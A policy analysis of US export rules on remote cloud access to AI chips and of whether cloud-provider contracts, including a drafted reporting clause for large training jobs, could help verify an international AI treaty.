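Section 744.24 applies to chips that suppliers export from the United States or move within or between foreign countries. It appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents 10,000 chips in Virginia, because those chips never leave the United States. The 2024 proposal would have covered that customer.

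### The 90-day deadline

Data centres that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". Operators have good reason to fear these restrictions even if they are never fined, because they could not expand or replace their machines without American chips.

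An operator that doesn't get a licence will have to cut the customer off or reduce the customer's rental below the threshold. Termination clauses like Amazon's would make this easy. It would be harder for an operator that signed a three-year contract with few exit rights. If that operator ended the service early, its customer could claim damages, arguing that a warning of future restrictions is not an order to stop.

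### How providers and lenders have responded

Bitdeer, a Singapore-based company that mines bitcoin and rents out AI chips, has published one of the first visible responses. According to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer AI Cloud Restricts Access Under U.S. Export Rules* (6 December), Bitdeer now blocks access to its AI cloud from internet addresses in D:5 countries and has strengthened its know-your-customer checks for all customers, including those with no connection to China.

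An internet address roughly shows where a user is, but section 744.24 depends on where a company has its headquarters, and the two often differ. In these examples, each customer wants 1,000 H100s in a Malaysian data centre, and the operator knows the facts.

| Customer | Does the operator need a licence under section 744.24? | Would blocking Chinese internet addresses stop the customer? |
|---|---|---|
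| A Shanghai company whose engineers work in Shanghai | Yes | Yes, unless they disguise their location |
| The same company's subsidiary in Singapore, with engineers there | Yes | No |
| A German company whose engineers work in Shanghai | No | Yes |
| A Malaysian reseller serving the Shanghai company | Yes | Only if the Shanghai engineers connect directly |

The address block is easy to implement and to show to a regulator, but it misses the Singapore subsidiary, which is the kind of customer the headquarters test is meant to cover. Compliance therefore depends mainly on the know-your-customer checks.

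Bitdeer's block also goes further than the threshold requires, because it covers the company's "Token" service as well as its chip rentals. Bitdeer blocks even someone in Beijing who sends a few questions to a hosted model, which uses far fewer than 759 chips. A provider may find it simpler to exclude a whole country than to keep a running total of what that country's companies use.

Banks, too, increasingly want data-centre borrowers to prove that they hold US export licences before they can draw on loans to buy advanced chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026), which put recent data-centre lending in South-east Asia at $48 billion. A data centre may therefore have to satisfy its bank about its customers before it buys any chips. Banks have also delayed plans to share some of these loans with other lenders because the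 borrowers might not get their licences, as AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026) reported.

Some of this caution comes from another part of the November rule. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customers are. Companies with a US parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. So a Malaysian cloud provider with no Chinese customers needs a licence for chips that AWS could bring into Malaysia without one. Both providers would still have to check their customers under section 744.24.

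### Support and objections

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it closed a gap that China had exploited for years.

Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's statements about the legal status of earlier data-centre deals "contestable". Operators that rented to Chinese companies before November can point out that the bureau itself treated such rentals as lawful in its 2009 and 2014 opinions. The firm also says companies should consider submitting comments on the rule's threshold and its method of adding up linked sites.

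Others have questioned how the rule came about. The bureau announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who had never before seen the bureau issue a rule it did not write. The officials who must now interpret words like "linked" did not choose them, though this doesn't show that the rule is badly designed.

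In South-east Asia the main worry is economic. Garekar (2026) wrote in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the rule could end the region's data-centre boom. Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, told operators to comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Analysts there expect slower growth. Malaysia had little choice, since the Commerce Department has said it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

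### Does anyone have to look at what the customer trains?

None of these rules appears to require a provider to inspect a customer's code, data or models. The sanctions warranty and the January rule concern who the customer is. Section 744.24 also concerns how much computing the customer can use, which the provider knows from its billing records.

One exception depends on what the customer does with the chips. Section 744.24 does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the programs that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. An operator that wants to serve a large Chinese video app under this exception needs some evidence that the chips are running a recommender. It could ask for a written promise and perhaps check it against its usage records. But the same company might also be developing a chatbot, and could quickly move chips between the two projects.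 To be certain, the operator would have to inspect the software or get the customer to prove what was running.

Section 744.24 treats every other kind of work the same regardless of purpose, although the bureau justified the rule by citing the danger of AI models that support weapons development and cyberattacks. Under this section, a data centre in Thailand would need a licence to let a Chinese hospital group train a cancer-screening model on 800 H100s, but not to let an obscure Chinese company rent 700 to train a model for hacking.

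## Could cloud contracts extend treaty verification to customers?

The US export rules reach cloud customers because the government can punish their providers. An international verification body would probably have no such power, so it would have to rely on national laws or on permission from providers and customers. Cloud contracts could grant that permission for some training jobs, but providers would have to change the contracts first.

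### What existing proposals ask of cloud providers

Much of the work on verifying AI agreements is about finding data centres and checking the chips inside them. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, described ten methods, including satellite images, customs data, whistle-blowers and inspections. Several could reveal a secret data centre. They work less well against a customer who rents chips in a known data centre, because the customer doesn't build or import anything.

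None of the ten methods uses cloud contracts, although contracts would help with one form of evasion that Wasil and colleagues mention. A company could avoid inspections by training its model in an organisation that has not registered as an AI developer. If that organisation rented 10,000 chips, the cloud provider's billing records would still show the rental.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives cloud providers a larger role. Companies that own or use thousands of AI chips would have to declare their clusters and what they use them for. A verifier would check that the declared uses follow the rules and that companies haven't left out any large use. The declarations would include models, training data and code, but companies would submit them through technology such as confidential computing, so the verifier would learn only whether the companies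 complied. Governments would impose these duties on the companies in their territory.

A duty to report could also help establish who was to blame for a violation. Baker and colleagues expect a provider to notice a forbidden job on its own machines sooner than an international verifier would. If the provider reports the job, the customer is probably at fault, but the provider may be complicit if it doesn't report it. It would be unfair to judge AWS this way today, because it has promised not to look at customers' content and has no treaty duty to report anything.

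The verification body might not deal with companies at all. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct verification, in which a state or an international institution checks the activity itself, from indirect verification, in which it relies on an intermediary such as a national regulator. In civil aviation, for example, an international organisation can judge whether countries have put agreed standards into their own laws. Harack and colleagues expect inspected states to prefer indirect verification because it protects their secrets, and inspecting states to prefer direct verification because it gives them more reliable information.

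*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that governments or an international regulator require cloud providers to verify their large customers, keep records of those customers' projects and report suspicious activity. Providers would have to refuse large amounts of computing to anyone they had not verified. According to the paper, voluntary disclosure is not enough on its own.

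*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives the most detail about records. A provider would report each large customer's total FLOP twice a year, backed by billing and utilisation records. The US government could make this a condition of chip sales to foreign providers. Avellar and Grunewald designed the scheme for export controls, but they think similar methods could later help to monitor AI agreements. They rate the scheme's effectiveness as medium because a sophisticated customer could still evade it.

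All the proposals that give cloud providers duties rely on law or licence conditions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* comes closest to a contractual approach, because it lists voluntary action by companies "without legal mandate" as one setting where its mechanisms could work. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) assesses only whether mechanisms are technically feasible and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which are the main difficulties with contracts.

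The best reason to consider contracts is that a provider can impose the same terms on a customer in a country that never joined the treaty. Law is a sensible place to start, because the parties to a treaty are states and states can give orders, but a national law has limited force abroad.

### From AWS to the verification body

A verification body that wanted to know about every very large training job on AWS would need AWS's help, which nothing in the AWS customer agreement requires AWS to give. The body would therefore need its own contract with AWS, setting out which records AWS would send, how often, and what would happen if AWS stopped sending them. AWS might accept such a contract to avoid a stricter law, but it has no obvious commercial reason to.

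AWS would then have to amend its standard terms. This is the easy part, because section 10 of its customer agreement makes changes effective as soon as AWS posts them. In Australia, however, AWS must give consumers and small businesses 30 days' notice of changes that are materially adverse to them, and a small AI company might qualify for this notice.

AWS should put the new clause in its service terms rather than its acceptable-use policy because, of the two, only the service terms take precedence over the confidentiality promise in section 1.4. AWS contracts with customers through 16 companies under 12 bodies of law, so courts might interpret the clause differently.

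Under section 10, a customer accepts new terms by continuing to use the service. That consent is weak if the customer is a developer on day 30 of a 90-day training job and can refuse only by abandoning the job. The developer might also have to keep paying, because section 11.2 leaves earlier commitments to buy capacity in place. It would be fairer for AWS to ask for consent when a customer orders a large cluster, much as Bedrock requires customers to opt in before they use certain models.

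Negotiated contracts are a bigger problem. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI fixes the acceptable-use policy, so CoreWeave would have to persuade OpenAI to accept a reporting clause, perhaps when OpenAI next wanted more chips. The developers with the most bargaining power are also the ones most likely to approach a treaty's limits.

AWS would also have to find out about people who use its chips through someone else. Section 6.4 bans resale, but AWS can agree to exceptions. Section 2.5 makes the customer responsible for its end users' compliance with the customer's obligations. The agreement's definition of end users includes people who get access "indirectly through another user", so a customer can be responsible for users several companies removed, but not for anyone who uses a separate AWS account.

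But a customer's end users have not consented to monitoring just because the customer is responsible for them. An end user who rents part of a cluster from an AWS customer has promised AWS nothing, and the customer may have promised to keep that user's name secret. The new clause would therefore have to require customers to get consent from anyone they let use the chips.

Finally, the verification body would have to receive the data and be able to demand it. The confidentiality rules already let AWS share usage records, though not customer content, fairly freely with a foreign body. But section 11.11 gives outsiders no rights under the customer agreement. If a developer refused to answer questions about its training job, only AWS could act, and it might not want to confront a customer paying it hundreds of millions of dollars.

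The treaty body might not hear about a dispute, because eight of the 16 Amazon companies, including those in Brazil, India and Australia, have agreed with their customers to keep arbitration secret. If a Brazilian developer convinced an arbitrator that the reporting clause was invalid, neither side could tell the body.

### What would a minimum clause say?

A short clause could deal with most of these problems. In plain words, AWS might tell its customers:

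1. This clause applies if you, together with companies under the same ownership, rent enough capacity from us to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in any 90 days.
2. Before you use that capacity, you must tell us who ultimately owns you, whether you will train an AI model, how much computation you expect the training to take, and whether it continues a job that began elsewhere.
3. We will send your answers to the verification body, along with your name, the number, type and location of the chips, the rental dates, and our own estimate of the computation.
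4. We will not send your data, code or models, or any measurements that could reveal them.
5. The body may use this information only to check compliance with the treaty. We will send you a copy, and you may correct mistakes within ten days.
6. If you let anyone else use the capacity, you must get the same answers from them, and their consent to this clause.
7. The body may enforce this clause against you and against us.
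8. This clause prevails over the rest of our agreement. If we withdraw it, it will still apply to capacity you have already ordered.

Part 1 exempts small customers. An H100 running at full speed for 90 days can perform about 7.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, so the clause would start to apply at about 1,300 chips. It counts companies under the same ownership together because a developer could otherwise divide its order among subsidiaries.

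A developer could still divide its order among providers. Suppose the treaty limited each training job to 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. At 40% utilisation, a developer would need a theoretical capacity of 1.25 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to reach that limit. To stay below the threshold at every provider, it would have to rent from 13 providers to finish in 90 days, or from four to finish in a year.

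Providers could catch this by comparing their customer lists. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a system like the one banks use to share signs of fraud. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) suggests private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. The draft clause does not apply to customers below the threshold, so it would not allow either method for them. A provider would need a second, lower threshold for sharing names with other providers.

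Part 2 would give AWS facts that it can't get from billing records and mostly has no right to demand now. If the clause required customers to provide these facts, a false answer would breach the contract, and AWS could suspend the customer for a material breach.

Part 3 names the recipient and lists the records, so the customer's consent is specific. Part 4 preserves the promise that customers probably care about most and also rules out sending very detailed power readings.

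AWS cannot guarantee part 5 by itself, because the body is not a party to the customer's contract. The body would have to make the same promise in its own contract with AWS. Customers get a chance to correct the record because AWS's estimate could easily be wrong, for example if AWS assumed the wrong number format.

Part 6 passes the duty on to resellers and their customers. AWS would still have no contract with a reseller's customers, so if one of them lied, AWS could only act against the reseller or cut off that customer's access.

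AWS would probably resist part 7 the most, because it reverses section 11.11 and exposes AWS to claims from an international organisation. Without part 7, that organisation could still enforce its own contract with AWS, but it could do nothing about a developer who refused to answer. Part 8 stops a customer from using section 1.4 to block a report, and stops AWS from releasing a customer from the clause partway through a training job.

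The clause does not forbid any training, so a developer could declare a job far above the treaty's limit without breaching the clause, and AWS would only report the job. AWS could ban such jobs in its acceptable-use policy, but then it would have to decide whether a customer had violated the treaty. Baker and colleagues likewise keep verification mostly separate from enforcement and leave penalties mainly to states.

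### One training job under three sets of rules

Suppose a Brazilian developer rents the 10,000 H100s from the earlier example for 90 days in an AWS-owned data centre in Virginia. Brazil and the United States have both joined a treaty that limits each training job to 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Although the chips are in the United States, the developer's contract is with Amazon's Brazilian company, and Brazilian law governs it.

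The verification body can't tell from the bill alone whether the developer has kept to the limit, which lies between the more realistic figure of 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and the ceiling of 7.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>. With 16-bit numbers, the developer would have to average 65% of the chips' maximum speed to break the limit, which is unlikely. With 8-bit numbers, about a third of the maximum would be enough.

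| What the body wants to know | Present terms | Amended terms | Amended terms backed by national law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did someone rent a large cluster? | Only if AWS chooses to say so | Yes | Yes, at every provider the law covers |
| Who was it? | Perhaps a name, if AWS decides that its privacy notice allows it | Name and declared owner | Name and an owner whom AWS has had to verify |
| Did they train a model? | No | The developer's answer | The developer's answer, with legal penalties for lying |
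| How much computation did they use? | At most, the ceiling of 7.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | The developer's forecast and AWS's estimate | Both figures, with a regulator able to check the records behind them |
| Was it part of a larger job? | No | Only if the developer says so | Possibly, from other providers' reports |
| What data and safety tests did they use? | No | No | Only if the law requires the developer to prove it |
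| What can anyone do if AWS stops reporting? | Nothing | The body can claim breach of contract | A regulator can also penalise AWS |

Under the current terms, the verification body depends on AWS's goodwill. It might be able to estimate the amount of large-scale training from anonymous figures, but it could not hold anyone to the treaty.

The amended terms would give the body the developer's name and a declaration to check. If the developer forecast 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and AWS's estimate was similar, the body might be satisfied. If the developer said it was only running a finished model for users, but the power readings looked like training, AWS's estimate would at least give the body reason to question the declaration. But the clause does not give the body the right to visit the developer or demand its logs.

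National law could do two things that the clause cannot. A US law could require every American provider to report, whatever its contracts said, so it would cover customers like OpenAI. A duty to report total computing would probably fall within the constitutional limits on searches. A Brazilian law could make a false declaration an offence and allow Brazilian officials to inspect the developer's own records.

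Each country's law would be weaker without the contract. US officials have little power to make a Brazilian company explain its work, but AWS can refuse to rent it chips until it does. Brazilian officials could question the company but would struggle to get AWS's billing records from Virginia. The contract lets AWS combine the company's answers with its own records before either government has to ask the other for help.

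The contract would matter even more if Brazil had not joined the treaty. The developer would have no treaty obligations, but it would still have to answer AWS's questions to get access to the chips. If Brazil had joined but the United States had not, AWS would be reporting voluntarily, and the US government could pressure it to stop.

### Would developers simply go elsewhere?

Developers with something to hide would have the most reason to avoid the clause, so if AWS alone adopted it, the body would mostly receive reports about developers who did not mind being monitored. Heim and Egan similarly warned the US government that acting alone on cloud access could push customers towards less regulated countries and encourage cloud companies to move abroad.

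For now, moving to another provider is hard because few companies can supply 10,000 linked chips, and US export rules give Washington influence over many of the foreign data centres that can. Baker and colleagues suggest that states use export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware in cooperative countries, since a state outside an agreement could rent chips to a party that wanted to cheat. But this argument depends on training staying concentrated in large data centres. Harack and colleagues plan for a world in which developers can spread the training of a large model over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, which would give them many more providers to choose from.

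Developers could also buy their own chips, and then no cloud contract would apply. The clause might even encourage this. However, a developer that leaves the cloud has to import chips, build or lease a data centre, and find a large supply of electricity. The customs checks, satellite images and energy monitoring that Wasil and colleagues describe are much better at detecting these steps than at detecting a cloud rental. A treaty would have to use national law to reach developers that already own their data centres.

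### Would providers lose their customers' trust?

If AWS agreed to report on customers' AI training, a European ministry that stores tax records with AWS might wonder what else the company would agree to report. Heim and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that oversight by cloud providers could make it harder for US companies to sell their services abroad, including to foreign governments.

AWS could answer that the clause applies only to very large orders and excludes content, so it would not affect the ministry's tax records. That answer is accurate, but a cautious ministry would know that AWS could change the clause as easily as it had introduced it.

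Heim and colleagues suggested protecting innocent customers by having providers report only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That might suit a national regulator with the power to investigate further, but it suits a treaty less well because the other parties need to be confident that no large job is missing from the reports. If AWS reported nothing for a year, those parties could not tell whether it had found no suspicious jobs or had not looked.

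Providers would lose fewer customers to one another if they all adopted the same clause at once. But competitors who agree on contract terms risk breaking antitrust law. Heim and Egan raised this concern about providers sharing information, and suggested that sending data only to the government could reduce the risk. A law that imposed the same duty on every provider would largely avoid the problem.

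### Could AWS withdraw the clause?

Section 10 would let AWS delete the clause as quickly as it had added it. Part 8 of the draft would keep the clause in force for capacity that customers had already ordered, but not for new orders. The body's best protection would be a long notice period in its own contract with AWS.

AWS already promises customers at least 12 months' notice before discontinuing an important feature they use, with some exceptions, and 90 days' notice before weakening a service guarantee. A year's notice to a verification body would give governments some time to pass a law or negotiate with other providers.

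AWS could still break its promise to the verification body and pay compensation. The body doesn't earn money from the reports, so its loss would be hard to price, and the contract would need to fix a sum in advance. Even that might not be enough if the US government told AWS to stop cooperating. National law is more durable than a contract, though governments can also repeal laws and leave treaties.

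### Would rival states believe each other's providers?

Neither China nor the United States would have much reason to believe a cloud provider from the other country, such as AWS or Alibaba, when it reported on developers from its own country. Heim and colleagues warned that a provider with close financial ties to a developer has an incentive to collude with it on false reports. A government that wanted its own developers to win could also pressure providers to collude.

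No clause in a customer contract can resolve a rival state's doubts about the cloud provider, because the clause only makes the customer accountable to that provider. The provider's reports would still have some value, because inspectors could check them. If AWS had declared 10,000 chips in one building and inspectors counted 15,000, they would know to ask about the other 5,000.

Researchers are working on equipment for such tests. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* aims to give both sides evidence of how a cluster is used, even if neither trusts the other's chips. Someone would still have to judge whether that use complied with the agreement. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* outlines a system meant for rival states. It would fit into existing data centres and protect the secrets of the companies using them.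 The paper is an early draft, and Cankaya invites specialists to point out its mistakes.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often make up for technology that isn't ready. But inspectors need permission from the provider and the host country to enter a data centre, and a customer's consent does not replace it.

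Harack and colleagues propose a more ambitious answer, a neutral data centre in a third country or under an international institution. Both sides would inspect the building and its equipment, and normally both would have to agree before anything entered or left. The centre would mainly run the calculations that check each side's claims, but states could also train models there. A state that left the agreement would then risk losing the computers it had placed there, giving it a reason to stay.

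A neutral data centre would also be the easiest place to use a reporting clause, because it would have no existing customers to persuade or contracts to renegotiate. Every developer could accept the clause before its first training job. But the centre would be difficult to build. According to Harack and colleagues, it faces security problems with no publicly known robust solution, and letting two rival states inspect everything would make those problems harder to solve.
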